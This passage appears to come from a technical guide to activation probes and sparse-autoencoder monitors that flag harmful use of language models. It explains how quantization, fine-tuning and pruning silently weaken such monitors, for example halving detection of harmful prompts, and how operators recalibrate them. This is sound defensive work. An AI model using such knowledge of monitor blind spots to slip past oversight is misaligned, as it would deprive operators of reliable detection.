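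Reviewers can also read the conversation, which often makes the purpose clear. A test of whether latents help should therefore compare reviewers who see only the text with reviewers who also see the latents, on the same mix of real and false alarms. A third group could receive a short explanation from a language model. The test should measure both time and mistakes, since a wrong label stated confidently could make reviewers faster but less accurate.

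Latents may be more useful for finding patterns across many alarms. If a latent for programming exercises is active in hundreds of false alarms, a developer can add harmless exercises to the training data.

### When an update makes a probe out of date

A probe and its threshold are fitted to one version of a model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested what happens when the same probe is used after the model changes. The test covered two models, four detection tasks and two main kinds of update, quantization and fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Fine-tuning trains the model further, here with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices.

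Quantization lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a drop of that size in 43% of cases, or 54% when it started from a quantized model. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, and probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar but safe ones were the least fragile.

The updated model usually still encoded the information, but in a different direction. In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A repair without labels often worked too. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix to map the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a case only had to regain half the lost AUROC or reach 0.70 to count as repaired.

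An update can change a monitor's false-positive rate while barely changing its AUROC. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking of scores, and so the AUROC, stays the same, but harmless conversations that scored just below the threshold now trigger alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured such changes in 18 tests on publicly released models, with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 1%. The rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

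In the worst case, switching from the base version of Mistral 7B to the chat version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. For the service with a million conversations, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. After another Mistral update, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator might not have noticed, because the monitor would have raised fewer alarms.

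Resetting the threshold is easy. The operator runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach, which is about the tenth-highest of 1,000. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim examined this repair in detail, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. But resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. After the worst update, the probe with the reset threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update.

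The monitor still needs a new threshold even if the new activations are mapped to the old ones. When Shire and Kim did this mapping with a matrix fitted by ridge regression, the false-positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

### Testing the SAE separately

A probe that still works after an update doesn't show that the SAE still works. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied the same SAE to Gemma 2 2B before and after rounding the model's weights. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its values before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9.

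| Bits per weight | Latents that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At seven bits, the model predicted text better than it had before rounding, although almost a fifth of the latents had changed noticeably. At six bits, every latent still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so most of the damage was partial. The test used simple rounding, and the more careful methods companies often use may do less damage. But it covered only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens, so it excluded many of the rare ones that could matter most for detecting misuse.

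Other changes to a model can leave an SAE largely usable. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested SAEs on models with some of their weights removed. For Gemma 3 1B, the unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4% when the Wanda method removed half the weights. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7%. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested SAEs on a language model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. An SAE trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained for it, except at the deepest layer tested. These results cover reconstruction and text prediction, so an operator still has to check whether detection works after the change.

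If the old SAE no longer fits the updated model, the operator may be able to train it further instead of starting again. McDougall and colleagues made their chat-model SAEs this way from their base-model SAEs, which sped up training and made the two versions easier to compare.

### What to redo after an update

For a direct probe, the operator first runs the stored examples through the new model to collect activations. The operator then measures the old probe's detection and false-positive rates on them, refits the probe if detection has fallen, and sets a new threshold in either case. With 4,000 labelled examples of 500 tokens each, the model processes two million tokens, 1/250 of the number Korznikov and colleagues used to train one SAE.

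An SAE probe requires all of this, plus a test of the SAE. The operator checks whether the latents the classifier uses still activate on harmful examples and stay inactive on harmless ones. If they do, refitting the classifier and its threshold may be enough. Otherwise, the operator can train the SAE further on the new model's activations, then validate the latents and refit the classifier.

A monitor reduced to 20 encoder rows is easier to maintain because the operator can adjust those rows directly with labelled examples and ignore the rest of the SAE. After the adjustment, the latents' old descriptions may no longer apply. If the operator uses the SAE only to search for new behaviours or explain alarms, a direct probe can monitor the updated model while the SAE is still being tested.
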